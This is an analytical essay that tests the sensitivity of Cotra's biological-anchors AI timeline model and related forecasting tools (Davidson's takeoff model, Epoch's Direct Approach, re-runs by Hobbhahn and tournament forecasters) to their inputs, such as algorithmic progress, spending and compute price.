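| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2040 | 2040 | 2039 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2047 | 2055 | 2055 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2053 | 2073 | 2073 |

(The first three columns after the anchor's name are Cotra's assumptions and what follows from them at a steady pace. The dates keep all her ceilings and use each anchor's median requirement.)

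The forecast needs some limit on how far the compute requirement can fall, because halving the medium-horizon requirement every two years until 2100 would shrink it by 12 orders of magnitude, to about 3e22 FLOP. That is roughly a thirtieth of the computation in one human lifetime, and less than developers had already used to train GPT-3.

But the limits look low compared with the evidence Cotra used for the pace. The AlexNet result alone is a gain of 1.6 orders of magnitude in seven years, more than half of what Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon anchor over eighty years. She also cited a benchmark of commercial optimisation software, which Hernandez and Brown describe. On fixed hardware, the time to solve its problems halved every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of nearly six orders of magnitude. That is more than she allowed even for the evolution anchor.

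That benchmark is an imperfect guide, because the head of a company that sells such software designed it and because solving scheduling problems is very different from training neural networks. Still, it shows steady improvement continuing well past three orders of magnitude. With the ceiling at 1,000 times, training a medium-horizon model in 2100 would still take 3e31 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude above the computation in one human lifetime. Some of that difference may be impossible to eliminate, since a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

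### Is the forecast insensitive to algorithmic progress?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in a dialogue with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He objects that new knowledge will make the calculation obsolete, and the imaginary Open Philanthropy answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with costs halving every two to three years. In Alexander's retelling in *Biological Anchors*, it makes a stronger claim: "The model isn't very sensitive to changes in that term." It then invites anyone who doubts this to set the term to something crazily high and see what happens.

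Threefold progress a year is a good test because it is more than twice as fast as the ImageNet trend and roughly matches the more recent measurements Alexander relies on. The table applies this rate from 2020 and also varies the ceiling.

| Ceiling on algorithmic progress | Halving every 2 years | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2044 | 2044 |
| 1,000 times (Cotra's assumption) | 2040 | 2039 |
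| 10,000 times | 2040 | 2036 |
| 100,000 times | 2040 | 2032 |
| None | 2040 | 2031 |

With Cotra's ceiling in place, a pace of tripling every year brings the crossing forward by about ten weeks. Removing the ceiling without changing the pace doesn't move the crossing at all. Both inputs would therefore look unimportant in an analysis that varied one at a time, but changing them together brings the crossing forward by more than eight years.

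Faster algorithmic progress would change the slow path's crossing date little, because algorithms have almost reached the limit by then. Even if they had reached it overnight in 2025, the crossing would still come in 2039. Slower progress can make a bigger difference. Halving every three years delays the crossing to 2042, and if algorithms stop improving in 2025, it comes in 2053.

With the price of computation that Cotra used in 2020, the gap on the central path closes in 2044, after algorithms and spending have both reached their ceilings, so speeding up either one makes no difference. Faster progress doesn't change the dates for the long-horizon and evolution anchors for the same reason. It does bring the dates for the short-horizon and genome anchors forward, by about three and four years respectively, because they become affordable while algorithms can still improve. This moves the early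 part of the probability curve more than the median, since both anchors are already likely to be affordable by the 2050s.

A faster pace matters more under Cotra's gradual curves. If the slow path had gained only two of its three orders of magnitude by around 2040, faster progress could supply the third and save about four years. That is still less than the eight or more years saved by lifting the limit.

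Hadshar found the same insensitivity in the full model. The tournament forecasters had predicted progress on ImageNet, so she lengthened their halving time to allow for the difference between image classification and transformative AI, and the results hardly changed. Her re-run kept Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. Because the forecasters also expected spending to grow slowly, most of the probability fell in later years, when algorithms would have reached those limits with either halving time.

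So the reply in Alexander's retelling is right about the halving time but wrong about algorithmic progress as a whole. In his later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. On the central path, that is true only if the correction includes the ceiling. Entering only the true pace into Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020 would have changed the forecast little.

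Yudkowsky himself objects more to the ceiling than to the pace. He points out that halving the computation needed every two to three years implies only about a fifty-fold gain between 2006 and 2021. Someone with fifty times more computation should then have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 using methods from before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thinks this is plainly false, because the older methods could not make use of so much computation. He expects more advances that, like deep learning, come from changes of method.

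He half-heartedly offers a way to quantify this. If the only known way to build a mind were to repeat evolution, it would take around 1e43 operations, and modern training methods have already brought that figure about ten orders of magnitude closer to the computation in a single brain. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insist on biological comparisons, but it shows how large the disagreement is. A new method that cut the computation required by seven orders of magnitude would have made the medium-horizon model affordable in 2025, while Cotra caps such reductions at three orders of magnitude by the end of the century.

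### Spending and its ceiling

Cotra forecast that spending on training runs would double every two years, based on how much money companies could raise. The largest AI companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so she thought a training run costing in the low hundreds of billions was plausible by 2040.

Cotra based her spending ceiling for a training run on government megaprojects such as the Apollo programme and, as Epoch AI notes, the Manhattan Project. These precedents suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more, which gives a total of 5% of one year's GDP. She then assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, so the run itself could cost up to 1% of one year's GDP.

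If spending stays at $1 billion, the central path closes the gap in 2057 instead of 2040. The algorithmic ceiling causes more than half of that delay. Algorithmic progress stops at the ceiling in 2040, so the last two orders of magnitude come only from the falling price of computation, at 8.3 years each. Without the ceiling, better algorithms and cheaper chips would close the gap by 2048.

Faster spending growth helps only until spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP. If spending doubles every year, it reaches that ceiling in 2033 and the gap closes in 2038. The gap would close in the same year if a government committed the full 1% in 2025. Without the ceiling, yearly doubling would close the gap in 2036. If both algorithms and spending jumped to their ceilings in 2025, the gap would still not close before 2036, because the remaining 1.5 orders of magnitude would depend on cheaper chips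 and economic growth.

How much the spending ceiling itself matters depends on the anchor.

| Anchor | No spending ceiling | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2040 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2040 | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2049 | 2055 | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2056 | 2073 | After 2100 |

The short-horizon model becomes affordable in 2033 at about $15 billion, which is below even the lower spending ceiling. The long-horizon model becomes affordable only after both spending and algorithmic progress have reached their limits. From then on, a ceiling ten times lower cuts the compute a developer can buy by a factor of ten, and each factor of ten takes 7.5 years to recover.

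Without a spending ceiling, the evolution anchor becomes affordable in 2056, but only if someone is willing to spend $48 trillion on one training run, more than three quarters of the largest economy's output that year. With the 1% ceiling, spending in 2100 is about $2.2 trillion. At Cotra's maximum of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2e36 FLOP, or the equivalent of 2e41 with the full 100,000-fold algorithmic gain. The evolution anchor's median is 1e41, so nearly half of its probability falls on amounts of compute that are still unaffordable when the forecast ends. The ceiling therefore matters a lot for estimating the chance of transformative AI this century, but little to a forecaster who expects short horizons.

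### The price of computation

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, as a compromise between two past trends. Prices had recently been halving every three to four years, and she thought this recent trend was probably more informative than the earlier, faster one. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of hardware. She also expected gains from chips designed for AI and, later, from new technologies such as optical computing. According to Hadshar, Cotra considered her hardware forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, and even less reliable after 2040.

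The late anchors depend most on those years. If the price of compute halves every 3.5 years, the central path crosses two years later, in 2041, but the long-horizon path crosses 11 years later, in 2066 instead of 2055. After spending and algorithms reach their ceilings, falling prices supply nine tenths of the remaining growth.

Small changes can also compound. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander tried a price halving time of 3.5 years, a spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP, economic growth of 2% and algorithmic progress close to the ImageNet rate. He also changed the anchor weights. Together, these changes moved the full model's median from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that they didn't do much.

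On the central path, which doesn't depend on the weights, his other changes delay the crossing by 12 years, to 2052. The lower spending ceiling alone would delay it by four years, and the slower price trend alone by two. Together they delay it by twice the sum of those figures, because each pushes the crossing further into the period of slow growth. His faster algorithms, the only change that should have made the crossing earlier, don't affect the date, because algorithms reach their ceiling long before 2052 with either his halving time or Cotra's.

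Pushing each trend to its extremes shows how much room the model gives it.

| Trend | Stops improving in 2025 | Cotra's assumption | Reaches its ceiling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 2053 | 2040 | 2039 |
| Spending | 2057 | 2040 | 2038 |
| FLOP per dollar | After 2100 | 2040 | 2027 |

By this test the price of computation matters most, even though it closes less of the gap before 2040 than either algorithms or spending. The price can fall by more than five orders of magnitude after 2025, while better algorithms and higher spending can each contribute a little over two. If prices stopped falling, the medium-horizon model would cost almost $8 trillion even with the best algorithms the forecast allows, and 1% of GDP would not cover that until well into the next century. The extremes aren't equally plausible, though, because nobody expected computation to become 260,000 times cheaper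 all at once.

The result supports nostalgebraist's criticism, discussed in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. Alexander replies that Moore's law turned out not to matter very much. With Cotra's ceilings in place, nostalgebraist's argument is stronger. But if algorithms improve threefold a year with no ceiling, the evidence favors Alexander, because the central path crosses in 2031 if prices keep falling and in 2032 if they never fall again.

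## The author's own scenarios and the tools for changing inputs

Cotra's own sensitivity analysis changes many inputs at once. Besides her best guess, she published a conservative forecast and an aggressive one, each in its own copy of the spreadsheet that turns inputs into dates. A scenario can change any of the spreadsheet's more than 30 inputs, including the weight of each anchor, the price and spending trends, and the pace and ceiling of algorithmic progress for each anchor.

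| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date (rounded) | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra described the outer figures as the limits of what she could defend, or could imagine coming to believe. She did not say how likely either scenario was, so the figures don't form a confidence interval, and there is no reason to think the average of the three would be a better forecast than her best guess.

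Epoch AI puts the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8% in the best-guess scenario, and even the aggressive scenario has a median of 2040. People who later got medians of about 2030 from the same model were ten years earlier than the limit its author had set.

### What a joint scenario hides

The conservative median is 40 years after the best guess, while the aggressive median is only ten years before it. Much of this asymmetry comes from the ceilings on growth. With Cotra's best-guess trends, her original price of computation and the medium-horizon anchor's algorithmic gain, a developer in 2050 can afford about 45 times as much effective compute as in 2040 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and a developer in 2090 can afford about 8,000 times as much as in 2050 (3.9 orders of magnitude). The conservative median is thus a little over twice as far from the best guess as the aggressive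 median in orders of magnitude, but four times as far in years.

Very different opinions can also produce the same median. The rough calculations below are not Cotra's, but each starts from her best guess and ends near 2040:

- A transformative model needs only as much computation per second as a brain, instead of ten times as much. The three neural network requirements fall by a factor of 63, more than the factor of 45 that separates 2050 from 2040.
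- Algorithms keep improving at the ImageNet pace, halving the requirement every 16 months, and never reach a ceiling. By 2040 the gain is 33,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.
- The forecaster moves about a quarter of the total weight from anchors that are still unaffordable in 2040 to anchors that are already affordable.

A forecaster who assumes no ceiling on algorithmic progress and one who assumes a smaller model would agree about 2040 but disagree about the rest of the century. Without the ceiling, practically every anchor is affordable by 2100, whereas a smaller model doesn't make the evolution anchor any more affordable. The three scenarios' medians alone don't show which of these assumptions lies behind the aggressive one.

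The probabilities for 2036 and 2100 don't determine the median either. Cotra's median is 2050, but a lognormal curve drawn through her best-guess figures, 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100, reaches only about 40% by 2060. Her curve rises quickly until about 2050 and much more slowly afterwards, and two points aren't enough to show that change.

None of the scenarios covers a political decision to slow AI down, because Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt research.

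### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, the edge of the range she had given two years earlier. Her personal probabilities were now 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons for the change roughly in order of importance but did not say how many years each one accounted for.

Cotra's top reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. For example, if people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated AI research made the field ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year. Automating a single field should take a smaller model, and Cotra thought AI research was unusually easy to learn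 from short tasks, so she lowered both the efficiency multiplier and the horizon length.

Her main argument for long horizons had been that transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with less computation than she had assumed, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. She also gave substantial weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, compared with 32 seconds at the middle of her old short-horizon range.

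Cotra placed the effects of AI's own success on research and spending further down her list. She had previously extended past trends without asking what drove them, but she now expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research on chips and algorithms, and early AI systems to do some of that research. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She listed the nearly tenfold correction to the price of computation last.

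That order does not match the model's arithmetic. With her original price, and with trends that grow steadily until they reach their ceilings, making the computation ten times more affordable moves a 2052 crossing to about 2045. A second factor of ten moves it to 2040, and a third only to 2038, because growth is much faster before 2040. The price correction therefore moves the date seven years earlier if a forecaster makes it first, but little more than two if other changes have already lowered the requirement a hundredfold. Dividing the total shift among the reasons for it requires fixing the order in which they apply.

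Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had earlier tested one of these changes by itself, releasing a version of the model that included a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis. Cotra said in early 2021 that this version would give a median of 2040 with her other assumptions unchanged. Adding that one anchor moved the model's date about as far as all the changes on the 2022 list together moved her personal forecast.

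Readers of the update objected to the shape of the new forecast, in which the probability rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only one a year between 2040 and 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started from a low level. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would find it hard to keep increasing that amount so fast. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and that this uncertainty should make the forecast's change in slope more gradual. The best-guess model has the same weakness, since its ceilings take effect on a fixed schedule.

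### Cotra's spreadsheet and notebook

Cotra published the model in two parts. The first is a notebook, a web page of Python code that anyone can edit and run, which builds the distribution of the training requirement. The second is a spreadsheet that imports that distribution and calculates when the computation becomes affordable. The blank template for the spreadsheet was still online in 2026.

The user can change an affordability trend by editing one entry in the spreadsheet. The entries for the price of computation are its starting value, halving time and limit. Those for spending are the starting cost, the doubling time, the largest share of GDP and the growth rate of the economy. Each anchor has its own weight, as well as its own halving time and ceiling for algorithmic progress. The probability reserved for requirements above every anchor has one value for 2025 and another for 2100,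 so it can change over time.

Horizon lengths and the brain's computation per second are harder to change because they are set in the notebook. As a shortcut, the spreadsheet lets users shift an anchor's whole distribution up or down by a chosen number of orders of magnitude. To represent a model that needs as much computation per second as a brain instead of ten times as much, a user could enter −1.8 for each of the neural network anchors and −1 for the genome anchor, since its number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the brain. The shortcut doesn't change a distribution's width, so someone who is less certain than Cotra still needs the notebook.

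The template's starting values are not the best guess. They give all six anchors equal weight, leave no probability for none of the anchors being right, and limit the total gain from better algorithms to zero orders of magnitude. Because of that limit, changing the halving time for algorithms has no effect.

Other assumptions have no cell at all. There is nowhere to enter a range for price or spending, and progress in AI can't feed back into either. The length of the training run is missing too, an omission that Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

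When it was released, the model linked to Elicit, a forecasting platform built by the research organisation Ought. According to *Draft report on AI timelines*, the link let users see other people's forecasts for individual inputs. Elicit is now an assistant for finding and summarising research papers.

A reviewer on the same page argues that the model is more flexible than its labels suggest, and that everyone should start from some variant of it instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. For example, someone who thinks data will be scarcer than computation could raise the training requirement and enter the expected improvement in data gathering in place of algorithmic progress. This substitution works because the spreadsheet only multiplies and divides. But the ceiling on algorithmic progress would then have to describe the limits of data gathering, and Cotra didn't choose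 its values for that purpose.

### Davidson's model of AI-assisted research

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a model in 2023 that includes the feedback missing from Cotra's spreadsheet. Users can change its inputs at takeoffspeeds.com and see how the path of automation changes.

The model treats the economy's cognitive work as a series of tasks, each needing more computation to automate than the last. AI takes over a task once a training run is large enough and there is enough computation to run the resulting AI, and people move to the remaining tasks. When AI can do 6% of the tasks, investors notice its value and spending accelerates. Davidson calls this point the wake-up. Automating research then speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, although each improvement takes more research than the one before.

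Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He based this on Cotra's work, but it enters the model as a single number, so a user can't adjust individual anchors. Another input, the effective FLOP gap, is the computation needed to automate all cognitive tasks divided by the computation needed to automate the easiest 20%. His best guess for it is 10,000. With these inputs, AI in the model can do 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040.

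Davidson's requirement of 1e36 FLOP is about 30 times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. On the worked example's central path, with Cotra's ceilings, a developer couldn't afford that much compute until about 2048. In Davidson's model, this happens eight years sooner. Feedback from automation explains part of the difference, but his model also has no fixed schedule for spending and research.

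A poor estimate of the underlying trend still made the forecast inaccurate, even though the model included feedback. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and the price of computation, but that both estimated algorithms were improving by about 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Re-runs of Davidson's model with newer data give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

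Davidson also tested how the training requirement affects the speed of the transition from 20% to full automation, which he calls takeoff.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 70% | 90% |

Kokotajlo suggested that users go through the five to ten most important variables one by one, enter their own values, and see what effect each has. This one-at-a-time analysis is reliable only if the inputs can vary independently.

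### An objection found in the code

A detailed critique of Davidson's model shows that two of its most important inputs are tied together. The code works out the computation needed for every level of automation from just the requirement for full automation, T, and the gap, g:

requirement for 20% = T ÷ g

requirement for 5% = T ÷ g^(9.5/7)

Suppose a user thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but has no new opinion about the easiest 20%. The user raises T from 1e36 to 1e39 and, to keep the 20% requirement unchanged, raises g from 1e4 to 1e7. Because g has a larger exponent in the second line, the requirement for 5% automation falls by a factor of 12. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, although the user only meant to make the hardest tasks harder.

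A user could have good reasons for such a change. AlphaStar and GPT-1, an early language model, had almost the same number of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 10,000 times more computation to train. A user might expect language models to automate the easiest fifth of cognitive work and still think the rest will need training that takes far more computation, like AlphaStar's.

The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depend on the gap, then tried two changes of opinion in both the original and the rewritten code.

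| New opinion | Effect on | Davidson's code | Revised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation is 1,000 times harder | 20% automation | Earlier | No change |
| | Length of takeoff | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Full automation is hardly harder than 20% automation | Wake-up | 3 years later | No change |
| | Full automation | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |

(The requirement for 20% automation stays at 1e32 FLOP throughout.)

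The second change lowers the requirement for full automation by four orders of magnitude, but in Davidson's code this brings the date only a little more than a year earlier. In Cotra's model, a change of that size moves the date by ten years or more. In Davidson's model, full automation can't come before 20% automation, and the best guess already puts the two only three and a half years apart. His code also delays the wake-up and the investment that follows it, which cancels most of the three and a half years that could have been gained.

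Davidson linked the two ends of the range because, if hard tasks turn out to be close together in difficulty, easy ones probably are too. The critic's version has the opposite fault, since evidence about the hard tasks doesn't change its estimates for the easy ones. In these examples, the choice between the two versions shifts the forecast date of full automation by about two years, far less than the gap between Cotra's scenarios. The choice has a much larger effect on a forecast of when investment will surge.

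The critique also challenges Davidson's conclusion from the model that, if the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a slower takeoff implies an earlier date for full automation. This is true when a user raises only the gap, because the early stages of automation become easier. But whatever makes takeoff slow may also affect other inputs. If some tasks are hard to automate, AI labour may also be a poorer substitute for the human researchers who are still needed. Raising the gap to 1e7, making that substitution harder and removing the model's trade-off between training compute and the compute needed to run the AI together give a slower takeoff and a later date.

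Davidson proposed that the training requirement include new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on how long the transition lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate. Redefining an input is riskier in this model than in Cotra's spreadsheet, because the training requirement also affects investment and research, and through them when any new tasks would appear.

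### Tools without biological anchors

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in 2023, keeps Cotra's division of the problem but takes the training requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training computation grows. Users can adjust investment, hardware price and performance, algorithmic progress, and the training requirement. They enter ranges instead of single values, and the model outputs a probability for each year. With the default inputs, the median is in the mid-2030s. Researchers have also run the model with inputs from a forecasting tournament.

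Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who developed the approach, imagine a judge trying to tell a model's writing from a person's. The closer the model's error is to the lowest achievable level, the more text the judge has to read. If the judge still can't tell after a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably write scientific papers. The computation needed to reach that point is an upper bound on what a transformative model requires, because such a model might not have to imitate people so closely.

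The computation required depends heavily on the length of that text. The amount an ideal judge must read is inversely proportional to the excess error, and under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, excess error is roughly proportional to computation to the power of −0.15. A text ten times longer therefore requires 10^(1/0.15) times as much computation, a factor of several million, whereas a horizon ten times longer in Cotra's model requires only ten times as much. Dropping the anchors removes the arguments about brains and evolution, but the result still depends on a guess about task length, and is more sensitive to it than Cotra's forecast is.

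The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. This model also sets the compute requirement without using the brain. It extends METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and the user chooses how long those tasks must be before AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. That choice and the trend together determine the effective compute required. Users can also choose whether the trend accelerates, continues at the same exponential rate or slows down. The rest of the model covers research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) and how quickly AI improves itself once it has surpassed human researchers.

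The project's earlier model predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted it in about 2032. Most of that shift came from better modeling of how automation speeds up research, and less of it from new data. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the developers, moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The developers' forecasts have become earlier again during 2026.

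## Re-runs with other people's forecasts

When other people put their own inputs into Cotra's model, those who lowered the training requirement got early dates. The late dates came from forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly and computation to get cheaper slowly.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed the size of the model, the anchor weights and the pace of algorithmic progress. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept Cotra's training requirement but replaced her trends with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. In a companion analysis, Hadshar put forecasts from the tournament's participants into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. Kokotajlo kept Cotra's trends and replaced her training requirement.

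| Re-run | Inputs changed | Median date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | None | 2052 | 46% by 2050 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | Efficiency multiplier, anchor weights, halving times for algorithms and price | 2036 | 75% by 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | Efficiency multiplier, anchor weights, halving time for algorithms | 2032 | 75% by 2038 |
| Hobbhahn, personal view | As in his best guess, with an allowance for wars, pandemics and other disruptions | 2041 | 75% by 2058 |
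| Tournament, median inputs | Spending, price, halving time for algorithms | 2090 | 20% by 2050 |
| Tournament, most aggressive inputs | Spending, price, halving time for algorithms | 2065 | 32% by 2050 |
| Tournament, most conservative inputs | Spending, price, halving time for algorithms | After 2100 | 7% by 2050 |
| Hadshar's own inputs | Spending, price, halving time for algorithms | Late 2040s | 53% by 2050 |
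| Kokotajlo | Training requirement | About 2030 | Not given |
| Direct Approach, default inputs | None | 2036 | 70% by 2050 |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters | Spending, pace of algorithmic progress | 2065 | 38% by 2050 |
| Direct Approach, tournament experts | Spending, pace of algorithmic progress | 2052 | 49% by 2050 |

(Hadshar gave only the probability for her own inputs. The median is an inference from it.)

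### Hobbhahn's smaller model

Hobbhahn listed his disagreements with Cotra's report first and then calculated how they changed the forecast date. He said he would have published the result if his date had been later than hers.

| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency multiplier | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Halving time, algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
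| Halving time, price | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Lifetime weight | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short-horizon weight | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome weight | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-horizon weight | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long-horizon weight | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Evolution weight | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Hobbhahn thought a transformative model would need about a third of a human brain's computation per second, whereas Cotra assumed it would need ten times as much as a brain. People have only one lifetime of experience to learn from, and he suspected that the brain is larger than it would otherwise need to be to compensate. An AI can learn from far more data and process much of it in parallel. He acknowledged that the brain's limited energy supply could have made it unusually efficient, in which case an AI might need more computation to match it.

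He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did because language models seemed to be progressing faster than the image classifiers she based her estimate on, and because AI was starting to help with research, for example by finding quicker ways to multiply matrices. He also thought her estimate missed the compilers, libraries and other software that get more out of the same chips. Some of that gain arguably belongs under the price of computation, where Cotra counted it in 2022 when she allowed for developers using a larger share of each chip's capacity.

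Hobbhahn cut the weight of the evolution anchor because modern training is much more efficient than natural selection, and because engineers can build in knowledge that evolution had to discover. He cut the genome anchor because he saw no good reason why a byte of genome should correspond to a parameter.

### How much each of his changes contributed

A rough calculation can separate the effects of the changes. The path used here and in the rest of the section resembles the one in the worked example, but it uses Cotra's original price of computation and her 2.5-year doubling time for spending, and it keeps her ceilings. It reaches a requirement of 4e35 FLOP in 2052, the same year as the full model's median, so it can stand in for the median as the inputs change.

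| Hobbhahn's change | Effect if he makes it first | Effect if he makes it last |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency multiplier | 13 years earlier | 15 or 16 years earlier |
| Anchor weights | 2 years earlier | 2 or 3 years earlier |
| Halving time, algorithms | None | Less than a year earlier |
| Halving time, price | 3 years later | 1 year later |

(The calculation uses 1.45 years, the middle of his range, for the algorithmic halving time.)

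Together the changes bring the path to about 2037, close to his published 2036, and nearly all of the shift comes from the multiplier. Lowering it from 10 to 0.3, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, cuts the medium-horizon requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, from 3e34 FLOP to about 6e31, because a smaller model also needs less data.

The new weights hardly affect the median. Hobbhahn moved nine points from the genome anchor to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. All three need less computation than the medium-horizon anchor, and their combined weight is still 35%. He also took seven points from the evolution anchor and gave five of them to the medium-horizon anchor, which raises the probability curve around 2052 by about 2.5 points, equivalent to shifting it a little under two years earlier. The weights matter slightly more with a smaller model, because the genome anchor's requirement falls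 less than the medium-horizon anchor's and the two end up about equal.

Faster algorithms make almost no difference because of the ceilings on algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander singles out Hobbhahn for correctly expecting algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. Hobbhahn was right about the direction, but his halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years is an improvement of 54% to 70% a year, far below the 200% that Alexander accepts as the true figure. His date is early because of the size he assumes for a transformative model, which nobody has been able to check, and not because of faster algorithms.

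His argument for the smaller model also conflicts somewhat with the formula he used. He thinks a model can be smaller than a brain because it can learn from more data than a person does. In Cotra's formula, smaller models need less data, so changing the multiplier also cuts the number of data points by a factor of 16. If the amount of data stayed the same, the requirement would fall by 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7, and the smaller model would bring the date forward by about eight years instead of 13. If the model needed more data, the date would move by even less.

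His changes affect the late part of the forecast most, because effective compute grows slowest there. The year by which the model gives a 75% chance moves from 2085 to 2052, while the year for a 10% chance moves only from 2032 to about 2025.

Hobbhahn's aggressive version cuts the model to a tenth of a brain and puts 56% of the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, yet its median is only four years earlier than that of his best guess. Affordable computation is growing fast by then, so even large reductions in the requirement save little time. The aggressive version also gives about a 15% chance that the computation was already affordable before 2025. Hobbhahn took seriously the possibility that a language model could become transformative with another tenfold increase in scale and some engineering.

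His personal view was later and more spread out than his best guess. He told readers to ignore the individual weights in his personal view because he had adjusted them to allow for disruptions that the model leaves out. He also estimated that the economic effects of a transformative model would appear up to four years after it became affordable.

In December 2023 Hobbhahn moved his own median to 2030 or earlier and wrote that even his aggressive version now seemed too conservative. The new date refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and is not an output of the model. He said he was confused about when AGI would transform the economy. He also withdrew his one argument for a later date, that the price of computation would fall more slowly. That argument relied on chips' performance at 32-bit precision, but AI training had moved to less precise arithmetic and to circuits designed for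 it, which were improving faster. Kokotajlo influenced him a good deal, and he considered Kokotajlo's intuitions about dates better than his own. Their agreement on about 2030 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### The tournament's forecasts in Cotra's model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, although the organisers had not designed them for that purpose. These were about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the computation needed to match AlexNet at classifying images. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters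 answered each one.

Hadshar inferred the rates of change in spending and price from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and in algorithms from forecasts for 2024 and 2030. She then applied each rate through 2100 in Cotra's spreadsheet.

| Input | Cotra | Tournament median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $70 million | $10 million |
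| Doubling time, spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 (2020 estimate), 3.8e18 (2022 estimate) | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Halving time, price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Halving time, algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

The median inputs give a 3% chance by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, with a median date of about 2090. Cotra's inputs give 8%, 46% and 78% for the same years. The experts' median forecasts would have given much the same result as the median inputs. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs, which gave 51% by 2050, produced a higher probability than Cotra's.

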